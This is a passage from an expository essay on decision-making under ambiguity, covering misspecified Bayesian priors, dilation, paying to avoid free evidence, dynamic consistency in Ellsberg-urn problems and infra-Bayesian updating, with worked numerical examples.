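If the true bias is 0.5, the two models are equally close and the posterior never settles. After 10,000 tosses, heads could easily lead tails by 100 through chance alone. The odds would then be more than 10³⁶ to one in favour of 0.7, and an agent with these beliefs would stake everything on that lead, even though a later run of tails could reverse the odds.

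Closeness in Berk's sense is about predicting the data as a whole, which may not be what the agent cares about. In a 2017 example by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, a Bayesian fits a curve to data points using models that assume the points scatter equally around the curve everywhere. In fact, about half of the points lie exactly on the curve and the rest are noisy. The correct curve is among the models, but the posterior favours needlessly complicated curves that follow the noise and predict new points badly. This happens because a mixture of several bad curves can describe the uneven noise better than the correct curve can on its own. Grünwald and van Ommen fix this by raising the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less and the agent learns more slowly.

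### A thousand good pulls and then a change

Berk's theorem doesn't cover a machine that changes, but the slot machines show what can happen. Suppose a Bayesian believes that arm 1 pays either 0.7 in every round or 0.3 in every round, and starts with even odds. Arm 2 pays 0.4. Each win on arm 1 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. After 1,000 pulls at 0.7, there are about 700 wins and 300 failures, so the odds are:

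$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{700-300}\approx 10^{147}$$

Arm 1 then drops to 0.3. Failures now outnumber wins by four in every ten pulls, so the odds take about 1,000 more pulls to return to even, and another three or so pass before the agent prefers arm 2. By then the agent has lost about 100 wins relative to arm 2, although it gained about 300 in the good period if it was playing then.

In Hill's terms, this Bayesian is so sure that the arm is steady that no evidence can change that belief. Using a set of priors doesn't help if they all make the same assumption. The imprecise beta model with s = 2 also treats the arm as steady. After the same 1,000 pulls, its lower limit would stay above 0.4 for about 3,000 pulls at the new rate, three times as long as for the Bayesian with two models. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would take almost exactly as long. Both are slower because they average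 over the entire record, while the Bayesian with two models only has to decide which one fits better. So misspecification is a problem for learning from a fixed set of models in general, whether or not the agent weighs them against each other.

In this case, a Bayesian agent can easily fix the problem by assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance, on every pull, that arm 1 has switched between its two rates. It can then never be much more than 99.9% sure of the current rate before a pull, however long the good run has been. When the arm drops to 0.3, the agent typically moves to arm 2 after about 20 pulls instead of 1,000. While the arm stays at 0.7, the added assumption does little harm, because the agent's forecast usually stays within a few thousandths of 0.7.

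So the misspecification reply works against a particular prior but is much weaker against Bayesians in general, because anyone who can describe how a model might fail can add that failure to the prior as another model with a small probability.

### When the set of models must stay small

But this can't go on forever, because an agent has limited memory and computing time and can hold only a small share of the possible models. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that no agent can fully model a world that contains the agent itself, or an opponent who can predict it.

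Its example is a game between Bob, a Bayesian, and a powerful predictor called Omega. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega picks one of them, and Bob may bet on the answer, winning 1.10 dollars if he is right and losing 1 dollar if he is wrong. Bob assumes that Omega's pick has nothing to do with his mistakes, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega knows how Bob would answer both questions and picks one he would get wrong whenever it can. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses:

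$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1-\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1.10=0.475\text{ dollars a round}$$

A robust agent whose set allows every way Omega might pick would refuse to bet and lose nothing, which is an advantage in a single round. Over many rounds, Bob can catch up without a full model of Omega. If he allows for the crude hypothesis that he wins a quarter of his bets against this opponent, he would stop betting after a few dozen rounds.

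The reply still holds before such a pattern shows, and for failures that none of the agent's models describes even crudely. A set of priors is useful in these cases because it can cover a huge variety of behaviour and still be very simple to state. "Anything between 0.3 and 0.7 in each round" takes only two numbers, whereas a single prior over the same possibilities needs a theory of how the rates change. But this same set prevented Aryal and colleagues' agent from learning, so an agent that uses such a set from the beginning gives up a lot of useful learning if one of the simple models is good enough.

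An agent with few models can instead keep them for as long as they predict well and fall back on the worst-case choice when they stop. Suppose the Bayesian who considers only steady rates of 0.7 and 0.3 checks arm 1 after every 50 pulls and moves permanently to arm 2 if that block had 20 wins or fewer. At a steady 0.7, a block fails this check about once in 100,000. At 0.3, it fails about 95% of the time. In the example with 1,000 good pulls, the agent would usually leave after 50 bad ones and lose about 5 wins relative to arm 2 instead of 100. The agent needs no model of how or why the machine changed, but the check can only catch changes that show up in the results before they do much damage.

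## A signal whose meaning is unknown

The evidence so far has been a record of past draws, tosses or plays, but an agent may also receive a single signal with no record to show what it means. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible. A robust agent that updates all its priors on the address can make a worse decision than it would have made without learning it.

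### Predicting with and without the signal

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives a simple version of the problem. An unknown quantity Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The agent sees a signal X, which is also 0 or 1, and then predicts Y. The loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The agent knows nothing about X or its relation to Y, so its set of priors contains every joint distribution of X and Y in which Y is 1 with probability 2/3.

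Suppose the agent makes its plan before it sees X. If it always predicts 1, its expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No plan can guarantee a smaller expected loss, because X and Y are independent under some of these distributions. The signal is then useless, and every plan has an expected loss of at least 1/3. So an agent that follows the worst-case rule predicts 1 whatever X is.

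Suppose the agent sees that X is 0 and updates each prior separately. Under one prior, X always equals Y, so Y must be 0. Under another, X always differs from Y, so Y must be 1. Other priors give every probability in between. The agent's probability that Y is 1 was exactly 2/3, and is now a range from 0 to 1. The same happens if X is 1.

Let q be the probability that Y is 1 given the signal, and let s be the probability with which the agent predicts 1. Its expected loss is:

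$$s(1-q)+(1-s)q$$

This equals s if q is 0, and 1 − s if q is 1. The larger of the two is smallest when s is 1/2, so the agent tosses a fair coin and has an expected loss of 1/2.

| True relation between X and Y | Always predict 1 | Predict the value of X | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always equals Y | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X is an independent fair coin | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X always differs from Y | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

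Tossing a coin is worse than always predicting 1 under every distribution in the set. The gap grows if the agent knows more about Y. If Y is 1 with probability 0.99, the agent's expected loss is 0.01 if it ignores the signal, but still 1/2 if it updates on it.

An agent that foresees this would pay up to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of the cost of a mistake to avoid seeing X, or 10 dollars if a mistake costs 60 dollars. Similarly, if two-thirds of the patients have flu, a doctor who reasoned this way would pay not to learn the address, because after learning it they would choose the treatment by tossing a coin.

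A Bayesian with no reason to associate either value of X with either value of Y would still put the probability that Y is 1 at 2/3 after seeing the signal, and would predict 1. Grünwald and Halpern show this for a uniform prior over how often X is 1 when Y is 1 and how often X is 1 when Y is 0.

Maximum likelihood updating also gives the right answer here, but for an odd reason. After X = 0, it keeps only the distributions in which X was certain to be 0, and in those Y is still 1 with probability 2/3. A likelihood threshold above 2/3 would also leave the agent predicting 1, but with a threshold of 0.1 the probability that Y is 1 could still be anything from 0 to 1. None of these rules helps if the agent knows that X is 0 exactly half the time. Every distribution then gives the signal probability 1/2, so the agent can't discard any. The probability that Y is 1 ranges from 1/3 to 1 after either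 signal, and the agent tosses a coin to choose its prediction.

### When any observation widens the range

Statisticians call this effect dilation. An observation dilates an event F if, for every possible result e:

$$\underline{P}(F\mid e)\;<\;\underline{P}(F)\;\le\;\overline{P}(F)\;<\;\overline{P}(F\mid e)$$

The lower and upper bars mark the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. In a simple example Peter Walley gave in 1991, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. It might always match the first toss, or never match it. Before the first toss, the probability that the second will land heads is 1/2. After the first toss, whichever way it lands, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect more generally in 1993.

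An agent can reasonably know in advance that it will become less certain, although this may seem absurd. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* uses an example of Seidenfeld's to show this. Someone thinks that the probability of Germany winning the next football World Cup is between 0.1 and 0.9. They also toss a fair coin, which has nothing to do with football. Let F be the event that either Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. The coin makes the probability of F exactly 1/2, whatever Germany's chances are.

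If the coin lands heads, F will happen only if Germany wins. If it lands tails, F will happen only if Germany doesn't win. Either way, the range for F widens to 0.1–0.9. The coin toss had hedged the person's uncertainty about football, and seeing the result removes the hedge.

This can affect a choice. Suppose the person must either pay 50 cents or take a bet that wins 1 euro if F happens and loses 1 euro if it doesn't. Before seeing the coin, they value the bet at 0 and take it. After seeing it, the bet's worst expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80 euros, so they pay the 50 cents. A robust agent that foresees this would pay up to 50 cents not to see the coin.

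### Good's theorem, and the step that fails

A Bayesian never has to do this. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected reward under a single prior can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose the evidence will show which one of the events E₁, E₂, … has happened. Then:

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)\mid E_k]\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k P(E_k)\,\mathbb{E}_P[r(a)\mid E_k]$$

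The left side is the expected reward from looking first and choosing the best action for each result. The right side is the expected reward from choosing one action in advance. An agent that looks could still take that same action whatever it sees, so looking can't lower the expected reward, and raises it if some result would change the choice. Leonard Savage had made the same point, writing that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

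*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet gains 3 dollars if the marble is black and loses 1 dollar if it is white. Someone who doesn't know which urn was chosen should take the bet, which is worth 1 dollar on average. Finding out first lets them bet only when it is urn X, which raises the average to 1.50 dollars.

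Evidence counts as free only if learning it leaves the rewards unchanged. Hearing who the murderer is in a detective novel costs no money, but it spoils the reading, so Good's theorem doesn't apply.

Now suppose the agent knows only that the two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total. The chance of drawing black is still 1/2 overall, so the bet is worth 1 dollar under every prior in the set. If the agent learns which urn the marble will come from, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is a loss of 1 dollar, so the robust agent refuses the bet and gets nothing. It would therefore pay up to 1 dollar to avoid learning which urn it is.

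Good's inequality still holds for every prior in the set, and Bradley and Steele use a committee to explain what nevertheless goes wrong. Mrs Black believes that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr White believes that they are all in urn Y. Each would like to know which urn it is if they could then decide alone. But the committee uses the worst-case rule, so Mr White's forecast makes it refuse the bet if it is urn X, and Mrs Black's forecast does if it is urn Y. Both members can foresee this and expect to gain nothing from finding out which urn it is, so they agree to pay to avoid finding out.

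The argument wrongly assumes that the same prior governs the choice after every result. If the marble is coming from urn X, the robust agent guards against X having no black marbles, and if it is coming from urn Y, the agent guards against Y having none. The urns can't both lack black marbles, since there are ten between them. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld had already described a similar problem in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

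The effect extends beyond the marble example. Bradley and Steele connect it to the classical independence axiom, which the worst-case rule gives up to allow hedging. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble between B and C to the same gamble between A and C. If the agent first learns that the gamble won't give C, it will choose A over B. If it chooses before learning this, it can take the gamble with B, which it prefers. It will therefore pay a little not to learn.

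### Opponents who pick before and after the signal

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of plan by imagining a bookie who wants the agent to lose and picks a distribution from the agent's set. The agent's best response depends on when the bookie picks.

In the early-choice game, the bookie picks a distribution before anyone sees the signal X. Chance then produces X, the agent predicts Y, and chance produces Y. The bookie can pick a distribution in which Y is always 0 when X = 0. But Y must still be 1 two-thirds of the time, so under such a distribution X can be 0 at most a third of the time. An agent that always predicts 1 has an expected loss of 1/3 whatever the bookie picks, and no other plan guarantees a lower expected loss.

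In the late-choice game, the bookie sees X before picking a distribution. If X is 0, the bookie can pick the one in which X always equals Y, and if X is 1, the one in which X always differs from Y. Y is then 0 in both cases, so an agent that always predicts 1 is always wrong. The best defence in this game is to update every prior and toss a coin. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the bookie also sees the signal, and may find it more useful than the agent does.

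Most agents have no bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, so they need another way to tell which game is closer to their situation. One test is whether the known probability of Y holds across all the signals together. If records show that two-thirds of all patients have flu, tuberculosis can't be the more likely diagnosis at every address. The doctor is therefore in something like the early-choice game and should ignore the address. The late-choice game is a better model if someone can see the signal and still change the outcome.

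If the bookie chooses early, the signal may also be evidence about which distribution the bookie picked. In another of their examples, the set contains only two distributions. With one choice of numbers, the first makes X equal to 0 in 90% of cases, and Y is 1 in 90% of those cases but in only 10% of the rest. The second is the same with the values of X swapped. X is nine times as likely to be 0 under the first distribution as under the second, so if X is 0, the first is the better explanation and Y is probably 1. If X is 1, the second is the better explanation, and Y is again probably 1. Always predicting 1 loses only 0.18 on average.

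Prior-by-prior updating discards this information. It leaves the agent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and no view about which is more credible, so the agent tosses a coin and loses 1/2. With a likelihood threshold above 1/9, the agent would keep only the better explanation and predict 1. In the late-choice game this inference would be a mistake, because the bookie could pick either distribution after seeing X.

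### When to ignore and when to condition

Grünwald and Halpern show that ignoring the signal is optimal in the early-choice game whenever, for every probability of Y that the set allows, the set also contains a distribution with that probability in which X and Y are independent. The bookie can then make the signal worthless without changing the probability of Y, so no plan that uses the signal can have a better guarantee than the best plan that ignores it.

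They also prove that updating every prior is optimal in both games if the set is rectangular, as it was for the slot machines that reset every round. The set in the prediction problem isn't rectangular, because combining one member's probabilities for the signal with other members' beliefs after seeing it could make Y always 0, which contradicts the known probability of 2/3.

Some problems call for neither policy. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a car is equally likely to be behind each. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats, so after the host opens a door, the probability that the car is behind the contestant's door could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

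Suppose ending up with a goat costs 1, and ending up with a goat after switching costs 1.1. There are three policies to compare:

- Always switch: The contestant gets a goat only if the car was behind their first door, so the expected loss is 1.1/3, or about 0.37.
- Ignore the host: All three doors still look equally good, and switching carries a risk of the extra cost, so the contestant stays. The expected loss is 2/3, or about 0.67.
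- Update every prior: The contestant switches with a probability of about 0.48, and the expected loss is about 0.52.

Always switching is the best plan by the worst-case rule, but the contestant wouldn't find it by ignoring the host or by updating on what the host does. A robust agent can't rely on either shortcut in general, so it has to compare whole plans.

### What would make the signal useful

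The case for ignoring X depends on knowing the probability of Y. If the agent didn't know that probability, its range for Y would be 0 to 1 even before the signal. It would toss a coin whether or not it looked at the signal, so it would have no reason to pay to avoid looking.

This result also depends on the agent knowing nothing about how X and Y are related. Suppose the agent learns that X equals Y at least 80% of the time. Predicting that Y equals X then has an expected loss of at most 0.2, which is better than 1/3. Updating every prior leads to the same plan, because the probability that Y is 1 is at most 0.375 after X = 0 and at least 0.77 after X = 1. With weaker information about the relation, ignoring the signal may or may not be best.

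The loss from a mistake may also depend on the signal. Grünwald and Halpern consider a case in which the loss is 2 if X differs from Y and 1 if they are equal. If Y is 1 half the time, an agent that always predicts 1 could lose as much as 1 on average, because X might differ from Y whenever Y is 0. The agent can instead guarantee an average loss of 2/3 by predicting the opposite of X with probability 2/3 and the value of X otherwise. Updating every prior gives the same plan, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the signal.

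Most importantly, the agent may see the values of both X and Y in earlier cases. The doctor could look up the addresses and eventual diagnoses of past patients. If the relation between X and Y is fixed, a robust agent can learn it with a likelihood threshold, as it did with the fixed urn. After nine past cases in which X equalled Y (both were 1 in six cases and 0 in three), an agent with a threshold of 0.1 would predict that Y equals X in the next case.

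A Bayesian can learn from such records too, but a very short record may mislead. Grünwald and Halpern suppose that X and Y are independent, that each is 1 half the time, and that the loss is 1.4 for wrongly predicting 1 and 1 for wrongly predicting 0. The best policy is to predict 0 every time. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen four past cases will sometimes see a pattern in them and predict 1, which raises the expected loss by more than a tenth.

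This is a weak reason to ignore the record. If X always equals Y, the same four cases let this Bayesian predict correctly every time, while an agent that always predicts 0 is wrong half the time. The possible gain from learning is much larger than the possible loss, as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge when they compare the two by regret. They also suggest a prior that assigns probability one half to X and Y being independent, which would help the Bayesian learn that the signal is useless.

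### Does paying for ignorance discredit the worst-case rule?

Seidenfeld argued in 2004 that an agent willing to pay to avoid evidence has a flawed decision rule. The objection is serious because anyone who thinks a signal is useless could surely look at it and disregard it for free.

Wheeler accepts the behaviour and concludes that Good's principle applies less widely than most decision theorists think. The principle was already known to fail in games with several players. Wheeler repeats an example by Martin Osborne in which a player earns 2 if neither player knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she learns the state and her opponent knows that she has. The information hurts her only because her opponent reacts to her having it. The example is therefore a reasonable defence of paying for ignorance in the late-choice game, but a poor one in the doctor's case, because a patient's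 disease doesn't change in response to what the doctor knows.

Some Bayesians may also have to refuse free information. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes agents are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. If they aren't, maximising expected reward can require them to turn evidence down. Like the robust agent, these Bayesians expect to use the evidence in a way they now think is bad. But their worry is that they won't follow their own updating rule, whereas the robust agent expects the problem to arise even if it does.

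Bradley and Steele set out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- It can be rational to hold a set of priors.
- Every plausible decision rule for such sets sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence.

They weaken the first claim to require only that a good rule never force an agent to avoid free evidence. The worst-case rule fails even this test. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better under every prior in the set, and they prove that this rule always permits looking at free evidence.

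In the marble problem, this rule permits both taking and refusing the bet once the agent knows which urn it is, so Mrs Black can't predict the committee's choice. For her, learning which urn it is could be worth anywhere from −0.50 to 1.50 dollars, depending on what the committee does, so she can't rule that out in favour of a sure 1 dollar. The rule avoids the objection partly because it gives so little guidance. In the prediction problem, it would permit any prediction after the signal, including the coin toss that made the agent worse off.

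Grünwald and Halpern instead blame the practice of updating the whole set of priors and then applying the worst-case rule again. They consider it more reasonable to ignore the signal or to choose the best plan in advance. I. J. Good's conclusion still holds for an agent that can commit to such a plan. One possible plan is to look at X and predict 1 anyway, so the chance to look can never lower the agent's best guarantee, and the agent has no reason to pay to avoid looking. Seidenfeld's objection therefore doesn't count against using the worst-case rule to choose a plan, provided the agent will stick to it. In the prediction problem, this means predicting 1 after seeing the signal, even though prior-by-prior updating would then allow any probability from 0 to 1.

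## An urn with a partial disclosure

An agent that chooses the best plan in advance must still carry it out after the evidence arrives, when it may prefer something else under its updated priors. Another of Ellsberg's urns illustrates the problem. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets 1 whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black, and gets 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The agent knows all this beforehand, so it can plan to bet on either black or red.

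### How the agent abandons its plan

Let p be the probability that the ball is black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The ball is red with probability 1/3 and yellow with probability 2/3 − p.

- Planning black: The agent wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever p is.
- Planning red: The agent wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability 1 − p. This could be as low as 1/3.

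The worst-case rule therefore recommends black. Now the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates each prior separately:

$$P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{p}{1/3+p},\qquad P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+p}$$

The probability of black now ranges from 0, if the urn has no black balls, to 2/3, if it has no yellow ones. The probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The agent bets on red because that guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while black guarantees no chance above 0. Judged from the start, this choice lowers its guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3, even though its plan had already allowed for the news.

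If the agent may toss a coin, it will toss one after the news and guarantee itself 1/2. Tossing a coin at the start would also have guaranteed 1/2, which is still less than 2/3.

A Bayesian doesn't have this problem. Before the news, black is better than red by the Bayesian's probability of black minus 1/3. After the news, that difference is divided by the probability of the news, so its sign can't change.

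The robust agent changes its mind because the yellow prize was a hedge. If the urn has few black balls, it has many yellow ones, and the agent wins with either. The news removes the hedge, much as the coin toss did in the football example of dilation. The agent then guards against an urn with no black balls, even though its plan would have won two-thirds of the time with that urn.

### Two problems that look the same after the news

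Now suppose yellow pays nothing. Planning black then guarantees 0 and planning red guarantees 1/3, so the robust agent plans red. Most people make the same pair of choices in Ellsberg's experiment without disclosure, betting on red when yellow loses and on black when yellow wins.

Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two problems offer exactly the same bets:

| Worst-case value | If yellow pays 1 | If yellow pays nothing |
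|---|---|---|
| Before the news | Black 2/3, red 1/3 | Black 0, red 1/3 |
| After prior-by-prior updating | Black 0, red 1/3 | Black 0, red 1/3 |
| After maximum likelihood updating | Black 2/3, red 1/3 | Black 2/3, red 1/3 |

Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior that made the news certain, in which all 60 balls are black. The agent then follows its plan when yellow pays 1 but abandons it when yellow pays nothing. Using a likelihood threshold instead only changes which of the two plans the agent abandons. With a threshold above 1/2, it bets on black in both problems, and with one below 1/2, it bets on red in both.

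All these rules satisfy consequentialism, the principle that choice after evidence depends only on outcomes that can still occur. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to follow through on both plans, but a consequentialist agent can't, because it treats the two problems alike after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that every updating rule economists had proposed for sets of priors reverses at least one of the two choices.

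Hanany and Klibanoff use a third option to block an agent from escaping by becoming exactly indifferent between red and black. On this urn, the option could be a certain payment of 0.6 once the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow pays 1, planning to take the payment guarantees an expected payoff of 0.6, compared with 2/3 for black. If yellow pays nothing, it guarantees 0.2, compared with 1/3 for red. So the agent shouldn't plan to take the payment in either problem. But if it gave red and black even odds after the news, it would take the payment in both.

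### Enlarging the set until the conflict disappears

Epstein and Schneider keep consequentialism, so they need the set of priors to be rectangular, as it was for the slot machines that reset every round.

To see what this means for the urn, let m be the probability that the ball isn't yellow, and r the probability that it is red if it isn't yellow. Each can be anything from 1/3 to 1. In the original set they are linked, because m times r must equal 1/3, the known share of red balls. A rectangular set has to contain every combination of the two, so the probability of red becomes:

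$$P(\text{red})=m\,r,\qquad\text{from}\quad \tfrac13\times\tfrac13=\tfrac19\quad\text{to}\quad 1\times 1=1$$

With the enlarged set, planning to bet on black guarantees 0, because the worst case takes the chance of hearing "not yellow" from an urn with no yellow balls and the chance of then winning from an urn with no black balls. Planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3. The agent now plans red and bets on red, so it is consistent, but only because it gave up the better plan in advance.

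It has also lost the one thing it knew about the urn, that exactly a third of the balls are red. It would pay only 1/9 for a bet that pays 1 on red, and nothing for a bet that wins on either black or yellow, although 60 of the 90 balls are one or the other.

Epstein and Schneider work through a milder version of this example. With the colours changed to match ours, their urn has between 15 and 45 black balls, and the probability of red in the rectangular set ranges from 1/5 to 5/9. The enlargement again reverses the agent's original choice. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, and they don't recommend the enlarged set for this urn.

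They also distinguish the models an agent thinks possible from the enlarged set it uses to choose. The enlarged set includes the effects of reasoning backwards from later decisions, so its range from 1/9 to 1 isn't an opinion about how many balls are red. This is a fair defence against the charge that the agent has forgotten what is in the urn, but the agent will still turn down good bets on red.

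The enlargement depends on what the agent expects to hear. If the agent expected to hear whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is 1/3 in every prior and the chance of black if the ball isn't red can be anything from 0 to 1. The set enlarged for the announcement about yellow would not be rectangular for the announcement about red. So the agent has to know in advance what kind of news it will get.

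Rectangular sets are much more natural when the agent's uncertainty starts afresh at each step. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity moves up or down by one each period, and the agent knows only a range for the chance of moving up. Researchers who study robust Markov decision processes usually make a similar assumption, letting the worst case in each state be independent of the worst case in every other. The agent can then work backwards from the last step, which is far easier than comparing whole plans. The urn doesn't fit this assumption because the number of black balls affects both the chance of the news and the chance of winning afterwards.

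### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and give up consequentialism instead. Their version of dynamic consistency concerns only the plan the agent has chosen. After the news, that plan must be at least as good as any other available plan that would have paid the same in the outcomes now ruled out.

The agent achieves this by applying Bayes' rule to only some of its priors. For the two bets on this urn, it can keep every prior under which its planned bet is at least as likely to win as the other one, and discard the rest:

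- If yellow pays 1, the agent planned black. It keeps the priors with at least 30 black balls, so the probability of black after the news is between 1/2 and 2/3. Black guarantees 1/2 and red guarantees 1/3.
- If yellow pays nothing, the agent planned red. It keeps the priors with at most 30 black balls, so the probability of red is between 1/2 and 1. Red guarantees 1/2 and black guarantees 0.

The agent carries out its plan in both problems. The sets used here are the largest that Hanany and Klibanoff's condition allows, so the agent keeps as much of its ambiguity as it can.

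The available options also affect which priors survive. If the agent could take 0.6 for certain, it would have to value its planned bet at 0.6 or more. It would then keep only priors with at least 45 black balls if yellow pays 1, and only priors with at most 20 if yellow pays nothing. The two sets of surviving priors do not overlap, even though the agent hears the same news in both cases.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a robust agent can't avoid this. A rule for updating the agent's set of probabilities can be dynamically consistent in every problem only if it takes account of the available options. The rule doesn't also have to depend on which of several equally good plans the agent chose, but a rule that ignores that choice can lose all the ambiguity. In one of their examples, the updated probability of a state ranges from 0.125 to 0.6 under one optimal plan and from 0.6 to about 0.78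 under another. A rule that has to work for both plans leaves only 0.6.

Sets chosen this way are hard to regard as beliefs about the urn, because they are chosen to make the plan look good. Hanany and Klibanoff themselves describe dynamic consistency as a kind of rationalisation. The method adequately describes someone who keeps to their plans, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how strongly the evidence supports red.

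Epstein and Schneider had already made a related objection to a different model. They argue that if the only aim is to justify one plan, a Bayesian with a single prior is enough. In the urn example, a Bayesian who is certain that all 60 balls are black would bet on black when yellow pays 1. That Bayesian would also bet on black when yellow pays nothing, but the robust agent wouldn't. No Bayesian with a single prior would strictly prefer black in one problem and red in the other, so Hanany and Klibanoff's approach can describe choices that a Bayesian model can't.

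The approach makes a difference only where there is a conflict to resolve. If the set is rectangular for the news in question, the version that keeps the most priors gives the same result as prior-by-prior updating. The agent with the two resetting slot machines would still pull arm 2 forever.

### Carrying the off-branch value forward

The agent can also keep all its priors and remember what each one implied about the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. Gilboa and Schmeidler described rules of this kind in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. To compare two actions after an event E, the agent fixes the reward it would have received if E hadn't happened and asks which action was the better plan before it learned E.

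Kosoy and Alex Appel later developed the idea for agents that learn from rewards, in a series of posts that Filan (2021) discussed with Kosoy in an interview. They call the theory infra-Bayesianism, and it is the basis of Aryal and colleagues' robust agent. Let g be the reward the agent would have received outside E. The agent then scores each action a by:

$$V(a)=\min_{P\in C}\Big\{P(E)\,\mathbb{E}_P[r(a)\mid E]\;+\;P(\text{not }E)\,\mathbb{E}_P[g\mid\text{not }E]\Big\}$$

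The second term is the off-branch value. Ordinary updating drops this term and divides the first by P(E), so it discards the probability each prior assigned to the news. For each prior, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps the probabilities of the remaining outcomes, without rescaling them to add to one, and a single number for the off-branch value.

With yellow paying 1, three of the possible urns give these figures:

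| Black and yellow balls | Probability of red | Probability of black | Off-branch value | Score of black | Score of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 and 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 and 60 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The lowest score is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, the same as before the news, so the agent bets on black. If yellow had paid nothing, every off-branch value would be 0. Black's lowest score would then be 0 and red's would be 1/3, so the agent would bet on red.

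Between these extremes, suppose that yellow pays an amount y. The lowest score is then 2y/3 for betting on black and 1/3 for betting on red, so the agent switches from red to black when y rises above 1/2. If the agent may randomise, it does best by betting on black with probability y. A black ball and a yellow ball are then worth the same to it on average, so it guarantees a score of (1 + y)/3 however many of each there are.

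If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theory also rescales the scores so that an action certain to pay 1 after the news has a value of 1, and an action certain to pay 0 has a value of 0:

$$\frac{V(a)-V(0)}{V(1)-V(0)}$$

This never changes which action is best. If yellow pays 1, V(0) is 0 and V(1) is 1, so the scores stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same values. If yellow pays nothing, V(1) is 1/3, so red's value becomes 1 and black's stays at 0, as if the urn had no black balls.

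Prior-by-prior updating also makes an assumption about the off-branch value, though a less obvious one. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for this kind of updating. Under the central axiom, if a bet is worth x after the news, then the same bet, changed to pay x whenever the reported event doesn't happen, should have been worth x beforehand. After "not yellow", the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0. So prior-by-prior updating compares them as if yellow would have paid 1/3 to someone who planned red and nothing to someone who planned black, when in fact it would have paid 1 to both.

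### When the evidence can't separate the models

Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy wrote under these names, give an example in which both models make the evidence equally likely. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- COPY: The agent gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
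- REVERSE HEADS: If the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If it lands heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails can only help. If the agent also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" instead, it expects 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Its best plan is therefore to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expectation of at least 0.5.

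Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so a likelihood threshold can't discard either one. After prior-by-prior updating, each answer might earn 1 or 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer "tails". But the off-branch value, which counts what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails, is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding it to what each answer earns after heads gives "tails" a worst case of 0.5 and "heads" a worst case of 0.25, as in the original plan.

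This agent has to know what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. That is easy here because one answer is clearly best. In general, the best action on each branch may depend on the plan for the others, so the agent has to compare whole plans first instead of considering one branch at a time. The update then lets it carry out the chosen plan without repeating the comparison.

### The theorem that consistent beliefs must be Bayesian

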